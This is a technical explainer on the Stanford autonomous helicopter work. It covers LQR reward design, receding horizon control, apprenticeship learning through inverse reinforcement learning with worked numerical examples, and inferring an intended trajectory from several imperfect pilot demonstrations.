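To measure how far the helicopter's orientation was from the target, Abbeel and colleagues used the single rotation that would turn the target orientation into the actual one. Three numbers describe this rotation as a vector, whose direction gives the axis and whose length gives the angle. Subtracting heading, pitch and roll angles works badly in a flip, because as the nose passes through the vertical, a two-degree change in pitch can make the heading and roll angles both jump by 180 degrees. The single rotation for the same change is two degrees about the pitch axis. Abbeel and colleagues chose this measure because it relates more directly to the rates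 of rotation, which makes the linear approximations more accurate.

By 2010, the Stanford team also converted velocities and rotation rates to the target's frame before comparing them. Suppose the target is flying north, nose first, at 5 meters per second, and the helicopter has the same velocity but its nose is 30 degrees off. Measured in its own frame, the helicopter has a sideways velocity of 2.5 meters per second that the target doesn't have. The conversion removes this apparent velocity error, leaving only the heading error.

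The first controllers tended to switch quickly between low and high control settings, and the helicopter flew poorly. The group added a penalty on the squared change in each control from one step to the next, which LQR can include if the state contains the previous controls. Penalizing the size of the controls wouldn't have the same effect, because it would penalize a large steady setting, which may be necessary, as much as one that reverses at the next step.

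The new cost worked well for funnels, in which the controls stay fairly steady, but it penalizes the fast control changes that flips and rolls need. In these maneuvers, the collective has to go from positive to negative and back within one rotation. The group therefore ran the method twice. The first run planned the best sequence of controls for a flight without disturbances. The second run designed the controller, but counted only departures from the plan as control inputs. For example, if the plan lowers the collective by 0.3 in one step and the controller lowers it by 0.35, only the extra 0.05 is penalized.

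The later controllers got this plan from the target trajectory, which included control inputs as well as states. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) penalized departures from the target's states, its controls, and the rate at which those controls changed.

A feedback rule pushes back only when there is an error, so a constant disturbance leaves a lasting error. If a steady wind moves the vehicle in the one-dimensional example by 1 meter per step, the rule u = −0.618s cancels the wind only once the vehicle is 1.618 meters off, and the vehicle stays there. A model with slightly wrong coefficients has a similar effect. Abbeel (2009) explains in his slides for the Berkeley course *CS 287* that a higher gain reduces a steady error but can cause problems if the system responds with a delay.

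The standard remedy is an integral term, which adds up past errors so that a small, lasting error eventually produces a large correction. In the helicopter's controller, each past orientation error lost one percent of its weight at every step. A constant error of one degree would build up to a sum of 99 degrees, so even a small coefficient on the sum penalized lasting errors heavily. The 2006 controllers ran at ten steps per second, so a past error lost half its weight in about seven seconds.

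The integral of the heading error mattered most in the funnels. Without it, the helicopter's heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees, and the controllers often failed entirely. When the heading is off by 30 degrees, a force meant to point straight ahead has a sideways component half its size. The corrections are then wrong, so the error grows and the linear approximation becomes even less accurate. With the integral term, the root-mean-square heading error was 15 degrees over twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel. The term seemed to matter less for flips and rolls.

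Penalizing the integral of the position error did not help, and higher weights on it often made the controllers unstable. Abbeel and colleagues suggest this may be because the rotor can push only along its own axis, which keeps changing direction as the helicopter turns.

Choosing the weights for all these terms was a separate problem, which the group approached with ideas from inverse reinforcement learning.

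### Starting from a target the helicopter can't fly

The first round of Gauss-Newton LQR uses linear approximations around the target trajectory. This worked for the funnels, but the hand-written targets for the 2006 flips and rolls were too far from anything the helicopter could fly. In the simulator, the first controller immediately left the target and reached states where its linear approximations were wrong. The controller was unstable there, and later rounds never fixed the problem.

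The group's solution was to begin with a problem in which control is trivial and change it gradually into the real one. They replaced the model's prediction with

next state = α × (target's next state) + (1 − α) × (model's next state).

At α = 0.999, the simulated helicopter follows the target almost regardless of what the controller does, so approximations around the target are accurate. At α = 0.9, if the model predicts that the helicopter will be 10 centimeters below the target at the next step, the simulation places it only 1 centimeter below. The group reduced α slowly to zero over successive rounds, so the path moves only a little between rounds and the approximations from one round are still useful in the next. At α = 0, the computer solves the original problem, starting from a nearby solution.

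Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the same difficulty with iterative LQR: linearization errors grow as the simulation moves forward. They recommend adding a cost for departing from the trajectory used for the linear approximation. Both remedies keep the simulated helicopter where the approximation is accurate, but the Stanford version changes the dynamics rather than the cost function.

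Mixing helps the algorithm converge, but it can't make an impossible target flyable. Coates and colleagues wrote a tic-toc trajectory by hand and repeatedly tried and failed to fly it using the 2006 control method. They succeeded on the first attempt with a target inferred from the pilot's flights.

The trick mattered much less for inferred targets, which were already nearly consistent with the dynamics. In principle, such a target is exactly flyable under the corrected model that comes with it, so a single LQR pass is enough. The group used this single-pass approach successfully. After a test flight, new data changed the model, and the old target no longer quite fit it. Inferring a new target would have taken several minutes, while updating the model and controller took seconds. A tank of fuel lasted about eight minutes, so keeping the old target allowed several test flights per tank. Gauss-Newton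 LQR could handle the mismatch, and mixing occasionally kept it from diverging.

### Recomputing the controller in flight

All the computation described so far takes place before takeoff. It produces a linear feedback rule for each moment of the maneuver, and each rule is accurate only near the planned trajectory. If a gust pushes the helicopter too far from that trajectory, performance deteriorates quickly.

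The group therefore adopted receding horizon control, a form of model predictive control. Twenty times a second, the ground computer reran Gauss-Newton LQR from the helicopter's current state over the next two seconds of flight and sent only the first control from the result.

Each two-second plan was too short to cover a whole maneuver, so the computer also needed a cost for the state in which the plan ended. Without one, it might choose a plan that looked good for two seconds but left the helicopter badly placed for what followed. For this cost, it used the cost-to-go function calculated before the flight. The function differed between maneuvers, so a single standard function wouldn't have been an obvious substitute. Abbeel and colleagues looked for combinations of errors that consistently dominated the function and found none.

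Each calculation had to finish within a twentieth of a second. The computer spent most of that time running a few rounds of Gauss-Newton LQR (the 2010 paper gives three in one place and four in another), starting from the previous step's solution. It evaluated the dynamics model about 52,000 times a second. If the rounds failed to converge, the computer used the feedback rule computed before the flight, then started over at the next step with mixing factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.

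In simulation, five seconds would have been the ideal horizon, because a helicopter pushed away by a disturbance could usually return fully to the target in that time, and the stored cost-to-go was accurate there. In two seconds it got about 80 percent of the way back, which was close enough. A horizon longer than two seconds would have left time for fewer rounds or delayed the commands. For the hardest maneuvers, the tic-toc and chaos, extra rounds helped substantially more than a longer horizon.

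The group then flew the second airshow repeatedly with horizons of two seconds, one second and zero. A horizon of zero means using only the feedback rules computed before the flight. In wind below 5 miles per hour, the helicopter completed the airshow every time, but it performed significantly worse with the shorter horizons. So in calm air, with a good target and a good model, the rules computed beforehand were enough to fly fourteen different maneuvers, though recomputation improved the flying.

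The receding horizon controller helped more in wind than in calm air. In winds of around 20 miles per hour, the group saw it complete maneuvers that they say were impossible without it. During one tic-toc, the wind blew the helicopter so far away that it had to turn inward by 90 degrees to get back. A linear rule for small departures from a tic-toc can't produce that turn. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for calm air, because the paper describes what the group observed on windy days and doesn't report repeated trials at each horizon.

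### No proof of the best controller, or of safety

LQR finds the best possible controller for a linear problem, but Gauss-Newton LQR is not guaranteed to do so for a nonlinear one. It is a local search that starts with one trajectory and improves it in small steps. With suitable step sizes, it converges to a local optimum, a controller that no small change would improve. A very different way of flying the maneuver might still perform better. Abbeel and colleagues knew of no guarantee about how good the local optimum would be, and used the mixing procedure because it worked well in practice.

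The researchers had no proof that the controller would keep a helicopter stable. LQR has known safety margins, which measure how much the strength or timing of the controls can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. But these margins apply to a linear system with an exactly known state. They don't cover changes in the helicopter's mass, engine, control motors or air density, and they don't account for recomputing the controller in flight. The researchers based their case for reliability on a large number of successful flights and simulator tests. They judged the system nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most maneuvers, and noted that a record of successful flights is also the only guarantee of a human pilot's reliability.

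Without proofs, the group needed some way to find the cause when a controller flew badly. Ng describes three checks that they used routinely:

- If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, the model is probably wrong. Ng agreed with a student that faulty hardware could produce the same result.
- If the human pilot's flights earn a higher total reward than the controller's, the algorithm has failed to find the best controller. A poor local optimum would show up in this way.
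- If the controller earns a higher total reward than the pilot but still flies worse, the reward function is wrong. It is giving high scores to bad flying, and a better optimizer won't help.

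## Setting the reward weights by inverse reinforcement learning and by hand

When a controller earns more reward than the pilot but flies worse, someone has to change the reward weights, and it is rarely obvious which ones or by how much. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proposed computing the weights from an expert's demonstrations. They had concluded from their work with several robots and from talking to engineers in industry that people often adjusted a reward function by hand until the behavior looked right, and that this was difficult enough to keep reinforcement learning from wider use. Two years later, the Stanford group tried the method on the helicopter, then went back to adjusting the weights by hand.

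### Matching the expert's totals

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Each feature φ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes some aspect of the state, such as whether a car has just hit another car. The designer supplies the features, and only the weights are unknown. The method assumes that the expert is trying to maximize this reward, though the expert may not succeed. The absolute values of the weights can add up to at most 1. This limit only fixes the scale, since doubling every weight doesn't change which controller is best.

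Over a run, a controller π accumulates a certain amount of each feature. Abbeel and Ng call the expected totals the controller's feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π ].

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which makes later steps count for less and keeps the totals finite. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the controller's expected total reward is w·μ(π), the sum of each feature's expected total times its weight. Two controllers with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, will do as well as the expert without knowing what the expert was trying to maximize. It can estimate μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations.

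An approximate match is enough. If μ(π) is within a distance ε of μ_E, then for the expert's true weights w*,

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which limits the dot product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. The second holds because w* has length at most 1. The bound limits how much better or worse the controller can be than the pilot, so a controller that closely matches a mediocre pilot will also be mediocre.

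The simpler of the paper's two algorithms finds such a match by repeated projection:

1. Start with any controller, and call its feature expectations μ̄.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
3. Compute the best controller for these weights, and its feature expectations μ.
4. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ. Go back to step 2.

In symbols, step 4 replaces μ̄ with μ̄ + λ(μ − μ̄), where

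λ = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖².

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning. It estimates a reward under which the expert does better than μ̄, and step 3 searches for a controller that does at least as well as the expert under that estimated reward. The paper's other algorithm replaces the projection with a search for the weights under which the expert outperforms every earlier controller by the largest margin. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, solves the same problem.

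### One round with two features

Suppose the task is to hover, and the two features are position error and stick movement, each scaled from 0 to 1. This invented example uses averages per time step instead of discounted totals to keep the numbers simple. The pilot averages 0.3 for position error and 0.2 for stick movement. The algorithm starts with a controller that never moves the sticks, so the helicopter drifts away.

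| | Position error | Stick movement |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (μ_E) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hands-off controller (μ̄) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weights (μ_E − μ̄) | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Best controller for these weights (μ) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| New μ̄ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New weights | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The first weights penalize position error and reward stick movement, because the hands-off controller moves the sticks less than the pilot does. The controller that maximizes this reward holds its position tightly and moves the sticks violently. Its reward is −0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.10, compared with −0.14 for the pilot and −0.54 for the hands-off controller.

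For the projection, μ − μ̄ is (−0.8, 0.8) and μ_E − μ̄ is (−0.6, 0.2), so λ = 0.64/1.28 = 0.5. The new μ̄ is halfway between the two controllers, which reduces its distance to the pilot from 0.63 to 0.28. The new weights penalize both features equally, which is a sensible reward for hovering.

The halfway point means choosing between the hands-off controller and the thrashing one by coin toss before each flight, not using a single controller that flies moderately well. The averages over many flights are closer to the pilot's, but no single flight looks anything like one of the pilot's.

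The algorithm ends with a collection of controllers. Whatever the expert's true weights are, at least one controller earns a reward within ε of the expert's, but identifying it requires those weights. The designer can choose a controller by examining at most k + 1 of them, or use the random mixture, which meets the guarantee on average.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is limited. The limit grows slightly faster than the number of features and the inverse square of the tolerance. They also gave a number of demonstrations that is sufficient for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ:

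m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With 24 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum score and 90 percent confidence, the bound comes to about 30,000 demonstrations. Like the bound for learning a dynamics model, it is far too pessimistic to use for planning an experiment. If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the chosen features, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error in the approximation.

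### Tests on a grid and a highway

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng tested the method only in simulation. One test used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a hidden reward. The learner could step in any of four directions, but 30 percent of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Each region had its own feature, so the reward had 64 weights.

The method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. One alternative, which copied the expert's action in any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Two others used the expert's typical actions in each region. They did better than plain copying at first but never reached the expert's level, because a single rule for a whole region was too crude.

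In this comparison, the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had the advantage of planning its moves with an exact model of the grid, while its competitors used only the demonstrations. The group had no such model of the helicopter.

The other test was a simulated highway. The learner drove at 25 meters per second, faster than all the other cars, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One researcher demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The styles included a "nice" one that avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds and the researchers picked a controller by inspection.

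The learned controllers recognizably imitated every style. The nice driver and its controller both spent 60 percent of the time in the right lane. The nasty driver was in collision about 12 percent of the time and its controller 13 percent, but the driver spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane and the controller only 32 percent. Nobody had written down a true reward for any style, so the researchers couldn't calculate how much reward the controllers received.

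The guarantee doesn't cover the weights, but most of them made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.08 for the nice style and 0.23 for the nasty one. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, yet the two lanes had almost identical weights, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The controller could match the driver reasonably well without a reward that reflected this preference.

Abbeel and Ng chose driving partly because traffic is different every time, so a learner can't succeed by repeating the expert's path. They contrasted this with Atkeson and Schaal's robot-arm experiment, where the reward penalized the squared distance from a demonstrated path. Helicopter aerobatics are closer to the robot-arm task, because a flip in place has a definite path to follow. Once someone has specified that path, the reward weights only have to determine which departures from it matter most.

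### Twenty-four features on a real helicopter

The helicopter's reward function suits the 2004 method because it is a weighted sum of features if the features are squared terms, and it is also quadratic in the errors, as LQR requires. In 2006 Abbeel and colleagues used 24 features: the squared errors in the helicopter's state, the squared control inputs, the squared changes in those inputs from one step to the next, and the squared integrals of the errors.

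If the penalty weight on an error is too small, the error can grow until the helicopter is flying in a way that the dynamics model doesn't predict well. If the weight is too large, the controller responds to small errors with large and possibly dangerous control movements. With 24 weights, it is hard to tell in advance which combinations will cause either problem.

The researchers recorded a pilot's flight and used the 2004 algorithm to find weights that would bring the controller closer to the pilot. The weights it generated along the way often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly. The same thing happens in the first round of the hovering example. The algorithm rewards stick movement only because the previous controller moved the sticks too little, and the resulting controller would be unsafe on a real aircraft. LQR doesn't allow a negative cost, so the helicopter couldn't have used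 this exact reward, but even a cost of zero would not penalize large or frequent stick movements. Abbeel and colleagues don't describe the individual failures, so this is only one plausible explanation.

The 2004 guarantee doesn't help here, because it applies to the finished collection of controllers as a whole and doesn't limit how badly any one of them may behave. A bad controller can destroy the helicopter in a real flight, whereas in the highway simulator it causes only simulated crashes.

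The group therefore chose the weights by hand. They compared the features of the controller's flights with those of the pilot's, picked out the ones that differed most, and raised or lowered their weights to reduce the differences. Then they repeated the comparison with the new controller. In their words, this followed "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. They report that it still converged in a few rounds, but they give no figures for how closely the final features matched.

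By 2009 the group's description had changed slightly. The reward now had 21 features, and the list no longer included integrals. The group described the manual procedure more specifically, as finding the feature that differed most from the pilot's, adjusting its penalty, and flying again. It also described the dangerous weights as arising in the early rounds, before the algorithm converges, whereas the 2006 paper had described them as occurring throughout.

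The simulator couldn't always be trusted to show which controllers were safe, as the flip showed. So even if only the early rounds were dangerous, running them in the simulator and flying only the final weights could still have been unsafe.

### Tuning the flip

For the flip, Abbeel and colleagues started by setting the entries of the cost matrices Q and R by hand instead of using weights from the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. After about an hour, they had a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator, but it oscillated on the real helicopter. Because the pilot's flips didn't oscillate, the researchers increased the penalty on changes in the control inputs, which gave them the final controller. They then used the same matrices for the roll.

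The researchers present this change as an application of the inverse reinforcement learning procedure, and in a loose sense it was. They saw one obvious difference between the pilot's flights and the controller's, and changed the weight most closely connected with it. But an engineer who had never seen a pilot fly would also have considered the oscillation a fault. The pilot's flips were more useful for showing how much stick movement the maneuver needed.

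The original reward may not have been wrong. The controller had flown well in the simulator and badly in reality, which by Ng's own rule of thumb suggests a fault in the dynamics model. The model left out several delays, and a controller that reacts too sharply to a delayed response can easily oscillate. Penalizing abrupt control changes makes the controller gentler and so less sensitive to such errors. The final weights may therefore have compensated for errors in the model as well as reflecting what the pilot cared about. Strict inverse reinforcement learning would treat them entirely as the pilot's preferences.

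In the conclusion of their 2006 paper, Abbeel and colleagues write that they used apprenticeship learning algorithms to determine the reward function. In the abstract, they write only that the pilot's flights helped them find it. The abstract is more accurate for the flip, because people chose every weight by hand and the pilot's flights prompted one correction.

The manual procedure still had an advantage over ordinary trial and error, because the researchers could compare the controller with a recorded flight. They could also reject weights that looked dangerous and ignore differences where the controller did better than the pilot. The strict algorithm tries to remove every difference from the pilot. If a controller stays closer to the target than the pilot does, the formula w = μ_E − μ̄ gives position error a positive weight, and the next reward encourages the helicopter to drift.

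### Targets that no helicopter could follow

The hand-written target for a flip had the helicopter rotate 360 degrees while staying at a fixed point. No helicopter can do this, so the controller always had to handle a substantial deviation from the target.

That made the choice of weights much more important. If a target is flyable, a good controller can bring all the errors close to zero, and the weights mainly affect how it recovers from a disturbance. If the target is impossible, some error has to remain, and the weights determine how it is divided among height, rotation rate and the other quantities being tracked. A controller with a large penalty on height errors tends to hurry through the part of the flip where the helicopter falls, while one with a large penalty on rotation rate errors keeps the flip even and lets the height vary more. Each flight is optimal under its own weights,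 but the two look different.

The hand-written target also makes it harder to learn weights from a pilot. Pilots often drift from their starting point during a flip without meaning to. This drift counts as a large position error when the target stays perfectly still. An algorithm that treats the drift as intended would therefore give position error too low a weight, even though the pilot was trying to stay in place.

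Abbeel and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a wide range of reward functions worked with inferred targets, which had often not been the case when the targets were specified by hand.

### What the 2006 controllers flew

The group flew four maneuvers with these methods:

| Maneuver | Data for the initial model | Rounds of model improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward flip | Five minutes of upright control sweeps | 0 | Repeated without pauses |
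| Sideways roll | Same as for the flip | 0 | Repeated without pauses |
| Tail-in funnel | The sweeps and the pilot's funnels | 2 | Twelve circuits, with errors of 1.5 meters in position and 15 degrees in heading |
| Nose-in funnel | Same as for the tail-in funnel | 2 | Highly repeatable circuits |

The errors for the tail-in funnel are root-mean-square values, a type of average that gives extra weight to large errors. Abbeel and colleagues chose the number of flips and rolls and the length of the funnels to show that the helicopter could have continued until it ran out of fuel or battery power.

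At the tail-in funnel's target speed of 5.3 meters per second, on a circle with a 5-meter radius, the helicopter leans about 30 degrees. The rotor has to produce about 15 percent more thrust than in a hover, because only part of the thrust holds the helicopter up.

The number of circuits is consistent with the length of the flight. In the target, the helicopter sped up along the circle at 0.8 meters per second squared at the start and slowed down at the same rate at the end. Each of these stretches takes 6.6 seconds and covers a little over half a circuit. A circuit at full speed takes 5.9 seconds, so a complete 80-second flight comes to about 12.4 circuits.

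A position error of 1.5 meters is slightly more than the helicopter's length, and the circle is only 10 meters across. The nose has to turn about 61 degrees per second to keep the tail pointing at the center, so a 15-degree heading error is equivalent to being about a quarter of a second early or late.

The most important thing in a funnel is that the helicopter passes through the same points on every circuit. Abbeel and colleagues say that expert pilots can keep up this accuracy for one or two circuits at most, and that the nose-in funnel was also hard for a human to match. They don't give measurements of a pilot's funnels, so the size of the autonomous helicopter's advantage is unknown.

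In 2010 Abbeel and colleagues described the old method's funnels as expert-level but its flips and rolls as novice-level. The helicopter performed the flips and rolls reliably, but significantly less well than the group's pilot did. During the rolls, the standard deviation of its position was about 4.6 meters, roughly twice that of the later method.

One likely reason for the difference is that the flip's target was impossible to fly, whatever the reward weights, while the funnel's was nearly flyable.

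But the dynamics models differed too. Only the funnel model's data included flights of the maneuver itself, by both the pilot and the computer, so the 2006 results can't separate the effect of a bad target from that of a worse model.

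## Inferring the intended trajectory from several imperfect demonstrations

The simplest replacement for the hand-written targets of 2006 would be the pilot's best flight, which is at least known to be flyable.

In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had similarly taught a robot arm to swing a pendulum upright from a human demonstration. Copying the person's movements didn't work, so they derived a reward function from the demonstration, learned a model of the task from the robot's repeated attempts, and used both to compute a movement. They also let the robot adjust its movement directly, without the model, to compensate for errors in the model's form. In a companion paper, *Learning tasks from a single demonstration* (1997), they wrote that learning a complex maneuver from one human demonstration is difficult.

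*Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, a short early account of the method by Coates, Abbeel and Ng, explains that a controller trained on a single demonstration can at best repeat it, mistakes included. The pilot would have to fly almost perfectly, which may be impossible in a maneuver as hard as the tic-toc. But a pilot's mistakes usually differ from flight to flight. If one flip drifts left, another drifts right and a third starts turning too slowly, the three flights together contain more information about the flip the pilot intended than any one of them.

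The Stanford group's 2008 algorithm estimates this intended trajectory from several flights and makes it the controller's target.

### Why an average isn't enough

Pilots never fly a maneuver with exactly the same timing twice, so simply averaging the helicopter's state at each moment after the start fails as a way to combine several flights.

Suppose a pilot rocks the helicopter back and forth once a second in two flights, by the same angle each time, but is 0.25 seconds later in one of them. The average of the two motions is

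½ sin(2πt) + ½ sin(2π(t − 0.25)) = cos(45°) × sin(2π(t − 0.125)).

Since cos(45°) is 0.71, the average has only 71 percent of the amplitude of either flight. A 30-degree swing would shrink to 21 degrees, although the pilot never flew a swing that small. With a lag of half a second, the two motions would cancel, and the target trajectory would have no rocking at all.

Averaging would be unsafe even if the timing matched perfectly, because the average of two flyable trajectories may not be flyable. Suppose that at one moment the helicopter is upright in one flight, and its thrust accelerates it upward at 10 meters per second squared, not counting gravity. In the other flight it is on its side, and its thrust accelerates it sideways at 20. The average is a 45-degree tilt with an upward acceleration of 5 and a sideways acceleration of 10. No helicopter could produce this combination, because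 a rotor tilted at 45 degrees pushes upward and sideways equally, however strong the thrust.

A useful method therefore has to line up the flights in time and account for the helicopter's dynamics. Lining up the flights is hard without knowing the trajectory they have in common, which is itself hard to estimate until they are lined up.

### A model of how the recordings arise

Coates and colleagues used a generative model, a set of equations for how hidden quantities could have produced the recorded data. Fitting the model means working backward from the data to those quantities. In this model, the main hidden quantity is the intended trajectory, and each recorded flight is a distorted, noisy copy of it.

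Let zₜ be the helicopter's intended state and control inputs at point t of the trajectory, and let yⱼ be the state and controls recorded at moment j of one demonstration. With some symbols changed for clarity, the model is:

- Intended trajectory: zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + βₜ + noise
- Model bias: βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + noise
- Position drift: δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + noise
- Prior knowledge: ρₜ = g(zₜ) + noise
- Recorded data: yⱼ = z[τⱼ] + δ[τⱼ] + noise
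- Time index: τⱼ₊₁ = τⱼ + 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities d₁, d₂ and d₃

All the demonstrations share z and β, but each has its own recorded data, drift, time indices and step probabilities. Every noise term follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and its own variance, which the algorithm also has to estimate.

The function f is the baseline model, fitted to general flight data. It makes each state in the intended trajectory follow approximately from the one before, so the trajectory can't be an arbitrary average. The noise allows for errors in f, which doesn't have to be very accurate. The trajectory also includes the controls, and f predicts that each control will stay where it is, so any stick movement has to come from the recordings.

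The baseline model makes large errors in aggressive maneuvers, so on its own it would pull the intended trajectory away from what the real helicopter does. The model bias β corrects each acceleration the model predicts. For every step of every demonstration, the researchers calculated the difference between the recorded state and the baseline model's prediction from the previous recorded state. They treated this difference as a noisy measurement of β.

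If the helicopter's upward acceleration at the bottom of a loop is 1g more than f predicts in every flight, β is roughly 1g there. An error that appears in only one flight has much less influence. The assumption that β changes slowly along the trajectory keeps it from following measurement noise. This simple correction was enough to infer the trajectory, though the group later used the aligned flights to fit richer local models.

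During a flip, the helicopter may drift from the pilot's intended position for seconds. The model can't explain this drift as noise in the recorded data, because it assumes that this noise is independent from one moment to the next.

Suppose the helicopter stays 2 meters too far east for 3 seconds while the computer records its position 100 times a second. If the noise were independent from one reading to the next, with a standard deviation of 1 meter, the average of those 300 readings would be accurate to about 6 centimeters, so the algorithm would give far too much weight to the 2-meter displacement. The drift term δ explains the displacement more plausibly, because it can move slowly away from zero and stay there. Coates and colleagues applied it only to position, so an unintended error in orientation or speed still counts as noise.

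Often the pilot can't describe a complete trajectory but has some prior knowledge about it, such as that a flip should stay in one place. The algorithm treats this knowledge as if it were another measurement. The function g calculates the relevant feature of the intended trajectory, and ρ is the value that feature should have.

Advice is particularly useful for position, because the recordings show only the sum of the intended position and the drift. Shifting the intended trajectory 1 meter east and every drift 1 meter west would leave that sum unchanged. The model treats small drifts as more likely, but if the helicopter drifted east in most of the flights, part of that drift would end up in the estimate of the intended trajectory. Advice that the helicopter should stay in place counters this error.

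The variance of the advice determines how firmly it applies. Suppose five flights put the helicopter an average of 1.5 meters east of the center at some moment, and each has a variance of 1 square meter. Leaving out the dynamics and drift, the best estimate weights each piece of information by one divided by its variance. Advice with a variance of 0.25 has a weight of 4, compared with 5 for the flights together, so the estimate is

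(5 × 1.5 + 4 × 0) / (5 + 4) = 0.83 meters.

With a variance of 0.05, the advice has a weight of 20 and the estimate falls to 0.3 meters. The estimate reaches zero only if the variance does, which is appropriate for flips because no helicopter can stay exactly in place while flipping. Coates and colleagues say the variance expresses their confidence in the advice, although they also list it among the quantities that the algorithm adjusts.

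### Letting time run at different speeds

The time index τⱼ gives the point on the intended trajectory that corresponds to recorded moment j, and it must advance from each recorded moment to the next. Coates and colleagues gave the intended trajectory twice as many points as the average demonstration, so an index that advances by 2 points each time matches the normal pace. If it advances by 1, the pilot is flying that part at half the normal pace, and if it advances by 3, at one and a half times the normal pace.

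This can correct the lag in the rocking example. If the intended trajectory follows the earlier flight, the index of the later flight can advance by 1 point at a time for the first half second, which puts it a quarter of a second behind. It then advances by 2 points at a time, and the two motions match.

*Multiple Alignment of Continuous Time Series* (Listgarten, Neal and colleagues, 2004) introduced the scheme for repeated laboratory measurements and speech. The model treats every recording as an unevenly sampled copy of one hidden signal, called the latent trace. The trace has slightly more than twice as many points as a recording. From one sample to the next, a recording moves forward 1 to 3 points along the trace, and the probabilities of these jumps are separate for each recording.

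They tested the model on recordings of ten people speaking the same sentence. Shifting and stretching each recording evenly didn't line up the sounds, because speakers linger on different words, but the model aligned them. It also aligned thirteen repeated measurements of proteins from *E. coli* bacteria.

The usual methods for such problems were variants of dynamic time warping, an algorithm that stretches and compresses one recording to match another. These methods require choosing one recording as the reference, which for the helicopter would have meant using one imperfect flight as the standard for all the others. Estimating a hidden signal from all the recordings avoids this choice.

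Listgarten and colleagues had no physical model of how their signal should develop, so they only penalized large jumps between neighboring points of the trace. This is equivalent to predicting that the next value will equal the present one. Coates and colleagues replaced this prediction with the helicopter's dynamics, then added the bias, drift and advice.

The helicopter model also omits the scaling in Listgarten and colleagues' model, which lets a recording be louder or fainter than the latent trace by an amount that can vary along the way. The helicopter model changes only the time at which each state occurs and doesn't rescale the state itself. Stretching time therefore can't fully explain a flip flown at half speed, since the recorded rotation rate would be half the intended one, and the mismatch would have to count as noise.

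Rescaling the rotation rate would not make the slow flip equivalent to the fast one either, because gravity would be unchanged and the helicopter would have twice as long to fall while on its side. Coates and colleagues intended the time indices for "small, gradual shifts" between flights, where the approximation is reasonable.

### The algorithm step by step

The recordings, the advice and the baseline model are known. The algorithm has to find the time indices τ, the step probabilities d, and the noise variances, which the papers write as Σ. It looks for the values that maximize

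log P(y, ρ, τ; Σ, d),

the log of the probability of the recordings, the advice and the time indices, taking all possible intended trajectories into account. Once it has these values, it holds them fixed and computes the single most likely intended trajectory.

Finding the best values all at once would be very difficult. Until the alignment is known, any recorded moment might correspond to many different points of the trajectory, so every unknown depends on many others. If the alignment were known, estimating the trajectory would be a standard problem, and so would estimating the alignment from a known trajectory. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two. Abbeel and colleagues give the steps as follows:

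1. Initialize. Set every noise variance to 1 and every step probability to one third. Spread each demonstration's time indices evenly from the start of the intended trajectory to the end.
2. Run a Kalman smoother with the current alignment and variances to estimate the intended trajectory.
3. Update the noise variances to fit these estimates.
4. Hold the estimated trajectory fixed, and use dynamic time warping to realign each demonstration with it.
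5. Count how often each demonstration's index now advances by 1, 2 or 3, and use the shares as its new step probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the results stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 are one round of expectation-maximization, which the group also used to set the noise levels of its flight sensors. Before each realignment, the researchers could have repeated these two steps until the variances settled, but a single round was enough in practice.

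#### Estimating the trajectory

During a flight, a Kalman filter can use only the measurements received so far. A Kalman smoother works on a finished recording, so it can also use later measurements. It runs through the data from start to end, like a filter, and then from end to start. If the helicopter comes out of a flip 2 meters too low, the smoother can use that error to help estimate how far it had fallen by the middle of the flip.

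The smoother estimates the intended state and controls, the model bias, and the drift of every demonstration. At each point of the trajectory, it combines the corrected dynamics model's prediction, all the recorded moments currently aligned with that point, and any advice. It weights them by their variances, as in the example of the five flights. This gives an estimate μ of each quantity and a variance σ² that measures the estimate's uncertainty. Since the dynamics are nonlinear, Abbeel and colleagues used an extended Kalman smoother, which linearizes them around the current estimate.

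The initial variances of 1 are arbitrary, and step 3 replaces them with values based on the data. For a single recorded quantity, the new variance of the noise is the average of

(y − μ)² + σ².

The first part measures how far the recordings are from the estimated trajectory, and the second allows for errors in the estimate. If the recorded speeds agree closely from flight to flight but the recorded positions don't, the algorithm gives the speeds more weight in the next round. A similar formula updates the variance of the dynamics model's errors.

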